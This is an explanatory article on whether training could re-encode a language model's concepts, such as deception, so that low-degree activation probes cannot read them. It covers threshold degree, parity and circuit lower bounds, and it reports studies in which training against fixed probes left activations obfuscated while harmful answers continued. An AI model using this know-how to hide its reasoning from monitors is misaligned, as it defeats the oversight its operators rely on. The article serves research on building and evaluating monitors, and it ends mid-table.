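# Can training push a model's internal concepts beyond the reach of low-degree monitors?

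## What it means for a concept to be out of a monitor's reach

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it produces a vector called an activation, often several thousand numbers long. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to detect one concept. A concept is any yes-or-no property of the input or of the model's behaviour, such as "this answer is deceptive". An activation monitor is a probe, or a combination of probes, used to flag inputs or behaviour that its builders care about, such as a request for malware.

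The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a cutoff. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cutoff places a flat boundary across it. Linear probes work often enough that many researchers hold the "linear representation hypothesis", the view that models store concepts along such directions. But a model need not store a concept that way. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its activations, the model might keep the concept but store it in a form that no simple formula can detect.

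A polynomial's degree is one measure of how complex it is. A degree-*d* monitor flags an input when a polynomial of degree at most *d* in the activations exceeds a cutoff. The degree is the largest number of activation entries multiplied together in any one term, so 3h₁ − h₂ has degree 1 and h₁h₂ + h₂ has degree 2. A linear probe is a degree-1 monitor because it compares a weighted sum of the entries to a cutoff. A degree-2 monitor can also use products of two entries.

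### Why monitors stay simple

Part of the reason is cost at run time. The obvious alternative to a probe, a second language model that reads every conversation, could double the cost of the service if it is as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes for cyberattack requests performed about as well as Gemini models prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs such probes in Gemini. They are more complex than a single weighted sum but still far smaller than a language model.

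Labels are the tighter constraint. A full polynomial of degree *d* in *n* variables has (*n* + *d* choose *d*) coefficients, a count that Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give as the reason why unrestricted high-degree probes soon become impractical. Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, has activations of length 4,096. A linear probe on them has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic has 8.4 million. A full cubic has 11.5 billion, more than the model itself. Labelled data comes in much smaller amounts: Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, worked with at most 1,000 examples per monitor. Overfitting sets in well before the cubic, too. When Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic to just 60 numbers, to decide whether a verb agrees with its subject, it was nearly perfect on the training data. On new data it trailed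 a much leaner quadratic by 7 to 13 points of AUROC. (AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

A rich probe's success may also be weak evidence about the model. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them, even one the model does not perform itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words by part of speech. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could only learn by memorising, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The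 neural network did only 0.1 points better on the real task but 21.6 points better on the random one, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a small neural network probe seemed to read an object's colour from the activations of six models, with scores of 0.82 to 0.88, but it did at least as well on shuffled labels. Whether the model or the probe computes the concept matters to anyone asking what the model represents, though it may not matter to an operator who only wants a reliable flag.

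### Threshold degree, and XOR by hand

Degree is simplest to study in Boolean functions, which take *n* bits and return yes or no. A function's threshold degree is the lowest degree of a real polynomial whose sign gives the right answer on every input. *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009) traces the formal study of threshold degree to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. Because only the sign has to be right, the threshold degree can be lower than the degree of the polynomial that equals the function. For bits coded as 0 and 1, the polynomial that equals "x₁ and x₂" is x₁x₂, which has degree 2. But x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive exactly when both bits are 1, so the threshold degree of AND is 1.

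XOR, which is true when two bits differ, is the smallest function that no linear rule can compute. With each bit coded as +1 or −1, a monitor for XOR should flag (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) but not (+1, +1) or (−1, −1). Suppose a linear rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive on the first two points and negative on the other two. Its values at the first two points add up to 2b, because the weights cancel, so b must be positive. Its values at the other two also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists, and no straight line separates the two pairs of points. The degree-2 rule −x₁x₂ is positive when the bits differ and negative when they match, so XOR has threshold degree 2.

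A linear rule can get three of the four points right, but its AUROC is still exactly 0.5. For example, x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive at both points where the bits differ and negative at (−1, −1), and it errs only at (+1, +1). Leaving aside the constant b, any linear rule gives the two points to flag scores p and −p, and the other two points scores q and −q. The AUROC is 0.5 because the comparisons between the two pairs balance out for any p and q.

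Lee and Kondor placed two such bits at random in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes on them. The linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501, which is chance, and the quadratic probe reached 1.000. The linear probe did not learn even the three-out-of-four rule because logistic regression, the standard fitting method, has its lowest loss on these four points when both weights are zero.

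Most Boolean functions on many bits need a higher-degree polynomial than XOR does. Anthony (2026) proved in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that a random function on *n* bits almost certainly has a threshold degree within 1/2 of *n*/2. A random yes-or-no rule on 100 bits would therefore almost certainly need a polynomial of degree 50, and parity, which extends XOR to many bits, needs degree 100. Low-degree monitors can't read almost any of these functions, but that doesn't tell us much about trained networks, since training does not pick functions at random.

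### Readout degree

Threshold degree is defined for functions on bits. A monitor reads activations, which are noisy and differ from model to model, so the measure that matters in practice is empirical. The readout degree of a concept at a given layer is the lowest degree at which a polynomial in that layer's activations detects the concept to a stated accuracy, such as an AUROC of 0.99. Suppose a layer stores two bits, *a* and *b*, along two directions and nothing else. The readout degree of "*a* and *b* differ" at that layer is 2. If the next layer computes whether they differ and writes the result along a third direction, the readout degree there is 1.

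Lee and Kondor made a very similar measurement on two small language models. They fed in sentences stating that A, B and C are each true or false, and looked for the lowest degree that reached an AUROC of 0.99. "A and B" needed degree 1, XOR needed 2 and the parity of all three needed 3, at every layer they tried. They conclude that the degree depends on the task and not on the layer. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because their polynomials took as input the scores of three linear probes, one for each statement, and not the raw activations. If the model had a direction for "A and B differ", the three probes could have missed it. Such directions do seem to exist. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that directions for the XOR of two features are common in real models. So the readout degree of a concept can fall as a model computes, and the worry is that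 training might raise it.

### Four reasons a monitor goes quiet

If a monitor that worked before a round of training stops firing afterwards, the most ordinary explanation is that the concept has moved to another direction. This happens even when nothing in training rewards evasion. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in routine ways. After fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), between 43% and 54% of the frozen probes had lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, depending on the type of fine-tuning. In the cases Duan checked, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so a linear (degree-1) probe could still read the concept, but along a different direction from the old one.

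Training may instead have re-encoded the concept, keeping the information intact but changing its form so that a monitor needs a higher degree to detect it. For example, a model that used to store "this answer is deceptive" as one bit along one direction might now store two bits that differ exactly when the answer is deceptive, where each bit on its own looks random. A linear probe will then fail however often it is retrained, but a quadratic probe will succeed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides the formal background by defining information relative to the family of predictors a monitor may use. If the monitor may use any function, a one-to-one change of form makes no difference, as *Conditional probing* (2021) points out. Re-encoding can therefore hide a concept only from a monitor limited to certain functions, and degree is one way to specify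 that limit.

The model may also have stopped representing the concept at that layer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a training objective meant to make activations easier to explain. After this training, even retrained linear probes were less accurate, though the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, which is plausible because the objective reduced all variation outside a small subspace. The probe results alone could not establish this. *Excess Separability* (2026), drawing on the probing literature, cautions that a failed linear probe shows only that a linear probe cannot read the concept at that point. The probes would also have failed if the model had re-encoded the concept in a form they cannot read.

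Finally, the monitor may stop flagging a behaviour because the behaviour has changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports both this outcome and one in which the concept moved. When the researchers trained models against fixed probes, the probes stopped flagging harmful answers but the models still gave them. Activations like these, which no longer trigger the monitor although the behaviour remains, are called obfuscated. A fresh linear probe could still read harmfulness from them. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the behaviour improved. On a test of honesty under pressure, one model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe. Linear probes fitted afterwards still separated honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 or more. Neither result involved a rise in the degree needed to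 read the concept, even where the training probes were non-linear.

### Telling them apart

Of these four, only re-encoding would put a concept out of reach of low-degree monitors in a lasting way. To test for it, an evaluator collects fresh activations from the model after training, refits probes of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and notes the first degree that reaches the required accuracy. The evaluator also checks the model's outputs to see whether the behaviour is still there.

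| What happened | Fixed probe | Retrained linear probe | Retrained higher-degree probe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept moved | fails | works | works | remains |
| Concept re-encoded | fails | fails | works from some degree upward | remains |
| Concept no longer represented at this layer | fails | fails | fails | may remain or go |
| Behaviour changed | has nothing to flag | usually works on labelled examples | usually works on labelled examples | gone |

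This test is harder to apply than to define. If every probe up to degree 3 fails, the concept may be gone or may need degree 4, and the coefficient counts above show how soon higher degrees become impractical to test. Success at a high degree is also ambiguous, because the probe itself may be computing the concept from the input. Each degree therefore needs its own random-label control, as in Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

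A successful probe of any degree does not show that the model relies on what the probe found. The usual way to check, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to remove the direction that a linear probe finds and see whether the model's performance changes. But a re-encoded concept may have no single direction to remove. In that case, the most practical sign that the model still uses the concept is that it continues to behave in a way that requires it.

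The question is then whether, for a given concept, layer and level of accuracy, training can raise the concept's readout degree while the model still uses the concept, and if so, how far. Threshold degree bears on how far the readout degree could rise in principle. Whether training would ever raise it that far depends on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments that include a probe's score in the reward. The choice of layer also matters, because a model that acts on a concept has to compute with it somewhere, and if any layer along the way represents the concept along a direction of its own, a linear probe at that layer is enough to read it.

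## Parity: the concept that needs the highest degree

Parity is true when the number of ones among *n* bits is odd. A short proof from the 1960s shows that its threshold degree is *n*. No function on *n* bits can have a higher one, because, as *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0* (Sherstov and Wu, 2019) points out, a polynomial of degree at most *n* can match any such function exactly. So if a model stored "this answer is deceptive" as the parity of ten bits, no monitor of degree nine or less could be right on every input. How often a low-degree monitor would be wrong is a separate question, and the answer is less favorable to concealment.

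### Perceptrons and their order

The perceptron was a pattern-recognising machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes it as a device that makes decisions by "adding up evidence obtained from many small experiments". Each experiment is a yes-or-no test on part of an image, such as whether two particular points are both black. The machine combines the results as a linear probe does, by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Learning changes only the weights and the threshold. Rosenblatt's group had studied how such machines learn, while Minsky and Papert asked what a perceptron could compute with the best possible weights.

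To answer that, they limited how many points each test may look at, because a test that could look at every point could recognize the whole pattern by itself. The order of a pattern is the smallest *k* for which some weighted vote of tests, each looking at no more than *k* points, gives the right answer on every image. Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it, and each such check involves three points. Connectedness has no fixed order. On a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined, some of the tests would have to look at many hundreds of points.

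Order equals threshold degree. A test on *k* points is a Boolean function of *k* bits, so a polynomial of degree at most *k* matches it, and a weighted sum of such polynomials also has degree at most *k*. Conversely, a product of *k* bits coded as 0 and 1 is a test on *k* points, because it equals 1 exactly when all of them are black. Regan, in *Polynomials and Combinatorial Definitions of Languages*, notes this correspondence and adds that the choice between 0/1 and +1/−1 coding does not affect the degree when only the sign of the output counts. A linear substitution turns one coding into the other.

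Some patterns that look difficult have low order. "Exactly *M* of the bits are ones" has order 2 however many bits there are. If *k* is the number of ones, the polynomial ½ − (*k* − *M*)² is positive only at *k* = *M*. It goes from negative to positive and back as *k* rises, which a quadratic can do because it can change sign twice.

### Averaging over symmetries

Minsky and Papert (1967) published the main method in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, two years before the book, and introduced it with the two-bit case. Suppose αx₁ + βx₂ − θ were positive when x₁ and x₂ differ and negative when they match. Swapping the bits does not change whether they differ, so αx₂ + βx₁ − θ would also be correct. So would the average of the two rules, γ(x₁ + x₂) − θ with γ = (α + β)/2, because the average of two positive numbers is positive and the average of two negative numbers is negative. But this average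 depends only on the number of ones. It would have to be negative at 0, positive at 1 and negative at 2, which is impossible because a straight line crosses zero at most once.

For two bits this only confirms what the previous section showed more directly. The advantage of averaging is that it works for any number of bits and any degree. The general version is the group invariance theorem. Let *G* be a group of permutations of the input bits, which means that *G* contains the reverse of each of its permutations and the result of performing any two in succession. Let *f* be a Boolean function that gives the same answer on *x* and on *gx* for every *g* in *G*, where *gx* is the input after the permutation. If a polynomial *p* of degree *d* has the right sign on every input, then so does its average over the group,

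p̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ p(gx), summed over all g in G.

The average also has degree at most *d*, and it takes the same value on *x* and *gx*.

The proof is short:

1. Take any input *x* on which *f* is true. Then *f* is true on every *gx*, so every p(gx) is positive, and so is their average. If *f* is false on *x*, every p(gx) is negative, and again so is the average.
2. Permuting the bits turns a product of *j* bits into another product of *j* bits. So each p(gx) has the same degree as *p*, and adding them up cannot raise it. (Terms may cancel, which can lower it.)
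3. Replacing *x* by *hx*, for some *h* in *G*, only changes the order in which the sum runs through the group. The total stays the same.

Researchers call this averaging symmetrization, and it makes the search for a polynomial much smaller. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 bits can have 166,751 different terms, but if the function is unchanged by every permutation, all products of the same size can share one coefficient, which leaves four numbers to choose. If no choice of those four works, no cubic works. For degree 1, Minsky and Papert showed that if the permutations that leave the function unchanged can move any bit to any other bit's position, a linear rule for the function can do no more than compare the number of ones with a cutoff.

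### Why parity has degree *n*

Parity does not change when the bits are permuted, so the group here can be all *n*! permutations. Suppose a polynomial *p* of degree *d* is positive on every input with an odd number of ones and negative on every input with an even number. After averaging over these permutations, its value depends only on the number of ones, *k*. This averaged value, P(k), is the mean of *p* over all inputs with exactly *k* ones.

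The next step is to check that P is a polynomial in *k* of degree at most *d*. Consider one term of *p*, a product of *j* different bits coded as 0 and 1. On an input with *k* ones, the product is 1 if all *j* of its bits are among those ones. The share of inputs for which this happens is

k(k − 1)…(k − j + 1) / n(n − 1)…(n − j + 1),

as Kothari, Kovacs-Deak and colleagues (2026), in *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*, set out in their modern version of the proof. The denominator is a constant and the numerator is a polynomial of degree *j* in *k*. Since *p* has no term with more than *d* bits, P has degree at most *d*.

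P(0) must be negative, P(1) positive, P(2) negative, and so on up to P(*n*). P therefore crosses zero between each pair of neighbouring integers from 0 to *n*, which gives it at least *n* roots. A nonzero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, so *d* is at least *n*. Degree *n* is also enough. If a one is coded as −1 and a zero as +1, the product of all the bits is −1 exactly when the number of ones is odd, so the negative of that product has the right sign on every input.

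A second proof is even shorter and, unlike the first, extends to monitors that make mistakes. Any product of fewer than *n* bits leaves out at least one bit, and flipping that bit changes the parity but not the product. This pairs each odd input with an even input that gives the same product, so the product has the same total over the odd inputs as over the even ones. The same is true of any polynomial of degree below *n*, because it is a weighted sum of such products. A polynomial with the right sign everywhere would have a positive total over the odd inputs and a negative total over the even ones, so its degree must be at least *n*. Anthony uses the fact that the two totals are equal for lower degrees, and states it as parity being orthogonal to every polynomial of degree below *n*.

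Parity and its negation are the only functions with threshold degree *n*, so only two of the 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions on ten bits need degree ten. When functions are written with values +1 and −1, any other function agrees with parity on some inputs and disagrees on others. We can therefore give each input a positive weight so that the agreements and disagreements have the same total weight. Multiplying the function's value on each input by that weight keeps its sign, but the products of the weighted values with parity now sum to zero. With bits coded as +1 and −1, that sum is proportional to the coefficient of the product of all *n* bits, so the polynomial for the weighted function has no term of degree *n*. This is a special case of a duality that the computer scientists James Aspnes, Richard Beigel, Merrick Furst and Steven Rudich proved, and which Anthony applies to random functions.

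Minsky and Papert also worked out how many terms a parity rule needs and how large its coefficients must be. With bits coded as 0 and 1, the rule has to include every product of one or more bits, which makes 1,023 products for ten bits. If the total must be above 2 for odd inputs and below 0 for even ones, the coefficient of the longest product must be larger than 2ⁿ in size. For 100 bits that is more than 10³⁰. They concluded that recognising parity this way was impractical. But the number of terms and the size of the coefficients depend partly on the coding. With bits coded as +1 and −1, the whole rule is one term with a coefficient of −1. Regan points out that, in general, a change of coding keeps the degree but can increase the number of terms exponentially. A high degree therefore always rules out low-degree monitors, while a large number of terms may only reflect an awkward choice of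 coordinates.

According to *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree*, symmetrization was essentially the only technique available for threshold degree for about forty years, but it works only for symmetric functions and some others derived from them. It averages over permutations of the bits that leave the function unchanged, so it can't be used on a function that has none.

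### Monitors that tolerate errors

The result so far is about a monitor that must be right on all 2ⁿ inputs. No real monitor meets that standard. The practical question is how many inputs the best rule of degree *d* gets wrong, and Aspnes, Beigel, Furst and Rudich answered it for parity in the early 1990s. When *n* − *d* is odd, the fewest possible errors are

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m), where m = (n − d − 1)/2

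and C(n, i) is the number of inputs with exactly *i* ones.

A rule that does this well is easy to construct. A polynomial of degree *d* in the number of ones can change sign *d* times, and those changes should go in the middle, because most inputs have about as many ones as zeros. For ten bits and degree 3, take (k − 4.5)(k − 5.5)(k − 6.5). It has the right sign when there are 4, 5, 6 or 7 ones. Outside that range its sign no longer changes, so it is right at 0, 2 and 9 ones and wrong at 1, 3, 8 and 10. The errors come to 10 + 120 + 45 + 1 = 176 inputs out of 1,024, which matches the formula.

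To see that no rule of the same degree can do better, suppose that a polynomial *p* of degree *d* gave the wrong sign on fewer inputs than the formula allows. The formula's total is also the number of coefficients in a general polynomial of degree *m* on *n* bits. So there are more coefficients to choose than there are errors, and some polynomial *q* of degree at most *m* is zero at every error without being zero everywhere. Now consider q²p. Its degree is at most 2*m* + *d* = *n* − 1, so by the pairing argument it has the same total over odd inputs as over even ones. But at the errors q²p is zero, and everywhere else it is either zero or has the right sign. As *q* is not zero everywhere, the total over odd inputs must be larger than the total over even inputs, which is a contradiction. (If *p* is exactly zero somewhere, a tiny shift in its constant term removes the problem.)

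When *n* − *d* is even, fixing one bit splits the inputs into two halves, each a parity problem on *n* − 1 bits. The formula applies to each half, and the fewest errors overall are twice the fewest for *n* − 1 bits. The table gives the resulting best accuracies when all inputs are equally likely, so guessing would score 50%.

| Degree of the rule | Errors on 10 bits (of 1,024 inputs) | Best accuracy, 10 bits | Best accuracy, 100 bits |
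|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | 62.3% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 260 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 176 | 82.8% | 61.8% |
| 5 | 56 | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 84.3% |

A low-degree monitor may still detect a concept with a high threshold degree if some errors are acceptable. Parity on 100 bits has threshold degree 100, but a rule of degree 9 is right on more than 80% of inputs, and one of degree 24 on more than 99%. The degree needed for a given accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of bits, *n*. For 99% accuracy it is roughly 2.3√*n*, or about 233 for ten thousand bits. *Real Advantage* (Razborov and Viola, 2012) gives the general reason. In nearly all inputs, the number of ones is within a few multiples of √*n* of *n*/2. A polynomial with degree of order √*n* can be correct on all inputs in that range, and therefore on nearly all inputs. This works for every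 function that depends only on the number of ones.

The cutoff lets a low-degree rule beat chance on parity, even though each of the rule's terms has the same average on odd and even inputs. Razborov and Viola studied polynomials without a cutoff, counting any output other than exactly 0 or 1 as an error. They proved that these do no better than chance on parity up to a degree of ½ log₂ log₂ *n*, which is 2 at 65,536 bits. They also note that work by Aspnes and colleagues implies that every increase in degree brings a gain when there is a cutoff.

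Accuracy overstates how useful these rules would be as monitors, though. The best linear rule for ten bits flags inputs with five or fewer ones. It catches 382 of the 512 odd inputs, but it also flags 256 of the 512 even ones. If "odd" stood for "deceptive", the monitor would catch three quarters of the deceptive answers and raise a false alarm on half of the honest ones. The rule beats guessing only because the most common count, five, is odd.

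For every even *n*, any linear probe, including this rule, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance. The earlier argument for XOR applies too, because flipping all the bits keeps the parity and reverses the score around the probe's constant.

The table also assumes that every combination of bits is equally common, which need not be true in a model. The accuracies depend on this assumption because it gives most inputs close to 50 ones, and the rules' errors fall on the rarer inputs with counts further from 50. If the number of ones were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the degree-9 rule that scores 81.6% in the table would be right only 54% of the time, though another rule of the same degree might do better.

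Even if a good rule exists, builders may not find it. A builder who knows which 100 bits matter can write down the degree-24 rule with 25 coefficients if they also know that only the sum of the bits counts. Otherwise, they have to fit more than 10²² coefficients. Even at degree 1, a trained probe can do worse than the best rule, as it did on XOR.

### High degree does not mean hard to compute

Threshold degree measures what one polynomial with a cutoff can do. A network with a second layer can do far more, and the 1967 paper already contains the construction that computes parity. Take *n* units that all count the ones in the input. The first fires if there is at least one, the second if there are at least two, and so on up to *n*. Then add the outputs with alternating signs:

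[k ≥ 1] − [k ≥ 2] + [k ≥ 3] − [k ≥ 4] + …

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With three 1s the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the sum is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Each unit is a linear rule, and the final step is a weighted sum. For 100 bits the network needs 100 units, which is very few for a language model. A model that reads the bits in sequence needs only a single running bit, which it flips each time it reads a 1.

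There is clearly room for such a network, though whether training would find one is a separate question. A model that hides a concept in a parity could use such a network to decode it with little computation, while a low-degree monitor on the layer that holds the bits could not decode it. But parity is a weighted sum of the counting units' outputs, so a linear probe on their layer can read it perfectly. The readout degree therefore falls from *n* to 1 in a single layer. Similarly, if any network makes a decision by comparing a weighted sum of its last layer with a cutoff, that decision has degree 1 in the last layer, however it depends on earlier layers.

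Even on the original bits, the degree depends on which operations a monitor may use. With bits coded as 0 and 1, XOR is exactly

(x₁ − x₂) / (1 − 2x₂),

which gives 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. Both the top and the bottom are linear. Kothari and colleagues note that for even *n*, parity is a ratio of two polynomials of degree *n*/2, so a monitor that can divide needs only half the degree. For 100 bits that is still 50. The more practical escape is the one the network uses, which is to apply a cutoff to several simple scores and then combine the results.

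Noise also makes parity harder to compute, for the model as well as the monitor. Minsky and Papert warned that high-order rules can depend on sharp thresholds, which makes them hard to build when the inputs are noisy. Parity is an extreme case because a single wrong bit reverses the answer. If each bit is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the parity of ten bits is right 91% of the time, and the parity of 100 bits only 57%. If those errors are in the activations themselves, no decoder that has only those bits can do better, whatever its degree. A model would therefore have to write all 100 bits almost perfectly to use a 100-bit parity.

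## Simple rules that still need high degree: ANDs of ORs and pairs of linear tests

A model is unlikely to store a concept as a parity, because a single wrong bit reverses the answer. Rules built from AND and OR are much closer to how people define concepts. For example, an answer is deceptive if the model has the right information and the answer contradicts it. Some of these rules, like parity, have a high threshold degree. But low-degree monitors tend to make fewer mistakes on them than on parity, and a few linear probes joined by AND can often compute them exactly.

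### A mark in every box

Minsky and Papert studied a rule on *m* boxes of 4m² bits each. The rule is an AND of ORs. It takes the OR of the bits in each box and then the AND of the results, so it is true if every box contains at least one bit equal to 1. A checklist has the same form if each item can be satisfied in many ways.

A polynomial of degree *m* is enough for this rule. If k₁, …, kₘ are the numbers of marks in the boxes, the product k₁k₂…kₘ is at least 1 when every box has a mark and 0 otherwise, so subtracting ½ gives the right sign.

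To see that no lower degree will do, suppose that a polynomial of degree *d* has the right sign on every input. Rearranging the bits inside a box does not affect the rule, so we can average the polynomial over all such rearrangements, as in the proof for parity. The result is a polynomial P(k₁, …, kₘ) in the counts alone, still of degree at most *d*. Now let *x* run through 0, 1, …, 2m, and for each *x* put (x − (2i − 1))² marks in box *i*. The largest of these counts is (2m − 1)², which fits in a box of 4m² bits. With two boxes, the counts are:

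| *x* | Marks in box 1, (x − 1)² | Marks in box 2, (x − 3)² | Does every box have a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | yes |

If *x* is even, every count is the square of an odd number, so no box is empty. If *x* is odd, exactly one box is empty. P therefore changes sign 2m times as *x* goes from 0 to 2m. Each count is a quadratic in *x*, so P is a polynomial in *x* of degree at most 2d. It has at least 2m roots, so *d* is at least *m*.

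The rule uses many more bits than parity to reach a given degree. Reaching degree m takes 4m³ bits, so degree 3 takes 108 and degree 10 takes 4,000, whereas parity needs only 3 and 10. If every bit had its own entry, one concept of degree 10 would fill almost all 4,096 entries of a Mistral-7B activation.

The threshold degree depends on the size of the boxes as well as their number. The opposite rule, "some box is empty", has the same threshold degree and is an OR of ANDs, with 4m² conditions in each AND. If every AND in an OR of ANDs has at most *w* conditions, the threshold degree is at most *w*, however many ANDs there are. Each AND is a product of at most *w* factors, and the sum of the products exceeds ½ exactly when at least one AND is true. So a rule like "A and B, or C and D, or E and F" needs at most degree 2.

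This relies on the monitor having a cutoff. In *The Approximate Degree of DNF and CNF Formulas*, Sherstov (2022) constructed rules of this kind on *n* bits, with a constant limit on the length of each AND. To stay within 1/3 of the right answer (0 or 1) on every input, a polynomial needs almost degree *n*.

Low-degree monitors can also do fairly well on the box rule if some errors are allowed. With three boxes of 36 bits, where each bit is independently a mark 4.3% of the time, the rule is true about half the time. A linear probe that flags five or more marks is right on about 76% of inputs, and its AUROC is about 0.84. By comparison, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on the parity of an even number of random bits. If marks are as common as blanks, the box rule hardly distinguishes between inputs, because it is false on only about four in 100 billion.

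Noise is a problem for this rule too, because the rule depends on whether a box has no marks or one. If each bit is wrong 1% of the time, an empty box of 36 bits has at least one false mark 30% of the time. For an empty box of 400 bits, the size needed for degree 10, that rises to 98%.

### Deeper rules

On *n* bits, the box rule has a threshold degree of order n^(1/3). Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio later proved that this is nearly the highest possible for an AND of ORs or an OR of ANDs of reasonable size: order n^(1/3) log *n* is always enough. Rules with more layers can need more. Sherstov and Wu (2019), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0*, considered circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs, the number of layers *k* is fixed, and the number of gates grows only as a power of *n*. For every *k*, they constructed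 such circuits with a threshold degree of at least a constant times

n^((k−1)/(k+1)) · (log n)^(−c), where c = ⌈(k−2)/2⌉ · ⌊(k−2)/2⌋ / (k+1).

The brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. With two layers, the formula gives n^(1/3), the same as for the boxes. With three it gives n^(1/2), and with four it gives n^(3/5), reduced slightly by the logarithm. As layers are added, the exponent of n approaches 1, the maximum.

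The random functions in Anthony's theorem also have a high threshold degree, but almost none of them has a short description. Sherstov and Wu's circuits have short descriptions, and a network with a few layers could evaluate them with little compute. However, their theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't give a numerical bound on the degree for an activation of a particular size.

### Dual polynomials

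The proofs for deeper circuits need a tool beyond averaging. A polynomial has the right sign everywhere if its coefficients satisfy a list of inequalities, one for each input. If no coefficients satisfy them all, some weighted combination of the inequalities is a contradiction. The weights, called a dual polynomial, prove that the degree is too low.

A dual polynomial gives each input a weight of zero or more, with a plus sign if the rule is true there and a minus sign if it is false. It proves that the threshold degree is above *d* if, for every polynomial of degree at most *d*, the weighted total of its values over the true inputs equals the weighted total over the false ones. The pairing argument for parity used the same method, with equal weights on all inputs.

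The proof that no linear probe can compute the two-box rule is short enough to check by hand. The five rows of the table get weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and each row's weight is split equally among all inputs with that row's counts. The true rows and the false rows each have total weight 8. The weighted total of marks in box 1 is 1·1 + 6·1 + 1·9 = 16 over the true rows and 4·0 + 4·4 = 16 over the false rows. Box 2 gives the same totals by symmetry. So every linear probe has the same average score on true and false inputs drawn in these proportions, and none can classify them all correctly. For *m* boxes, the weights are the binomial coefficients C(2m, x).

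*The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* uses a theorem of Paul Gordan to show that a dual polynomial always exists if the threshold degree is above *d*. Averaging has no such guarantee, because it replaces a polynomial in many variables with a simpler one and discards whatever the average does not preserve. For this reason, Bun and Thaler (2017), in *A Nearly Optimal Lower Bound on the Approximate Degree of AC^0*, call averaging lossy and dual polynomials lossless.

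The AND-OR tree is an AND of *n* ORs on *n* bits each. A polynomial that stays within a constant error of the right answer on every input needs degree of order *n*, but this went unproven for nearly two decades. Kretschmer (2019), in *Lower Bounding the AND-OR Tree via Symmetrization*, reports that early proofs by averaging gave lower bounds of only √n and then √(n log n). Sherstov and, independently, Bun and Thaler proved the full bound in 2013 using dual polynomials, though good dual polynomials are hard to find. Kretschmer then came within a logarithmic factor of the same bound with a richer form of averaging, which shows that the early proofs had not used the method to its full strength.

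### Two linear tests at once

A concept can have high degree even if the model doesn't store it in thousands of bits. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores of two linear probes, each with its cutoff subtracted, so that a positive score means "high". The rule "both scores are high" is an AND of two linear tests, which computer scientists call an intersection of two halfspaces. A halfspace is the set of inputs that pass one linear test.

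If the scores can be any real numbers, no polynomial of any degree computes this rule. Bun and Juvekar (2026) give a short proof in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*. Suppose a polynomial *p* is positive when both scores are positive and negative when at least one is negative. Near the point where both scores are zero, the lowest-degree terms of *p* outweigh the rest, so their sum must have the right sign wherever it is not zero. If their degree is even, flipping the signs of both scores leaves this sum unchanged, but "both high" and "both low" need opposite signs. If their degree is odd, flipping them reverses the sign of the sum, but "first high, second low" and "first low, second high" both need a negative sign. Both cases contradict the assumption about *p*.

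A polynomial in the whole activation does no better than one in s₁ and s₂ alone. As long as the two probes point in different directions, we can give s₁ and s₂ any values by varying the activation, and over those variations the polynomial reduces to one in s₁ and s₂ of the same or lower degree.

The proof depends on inputs extremely close to both cutoffs, so it fails if there are none. The gap between the inputs and the cutoff is called a margin. Suppose that we scale the scores so that none is larger than 1 in size, and that none is smaller than η. The degree needed then depends on η:

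| Margin η | A degree that is enough |
|---|---|
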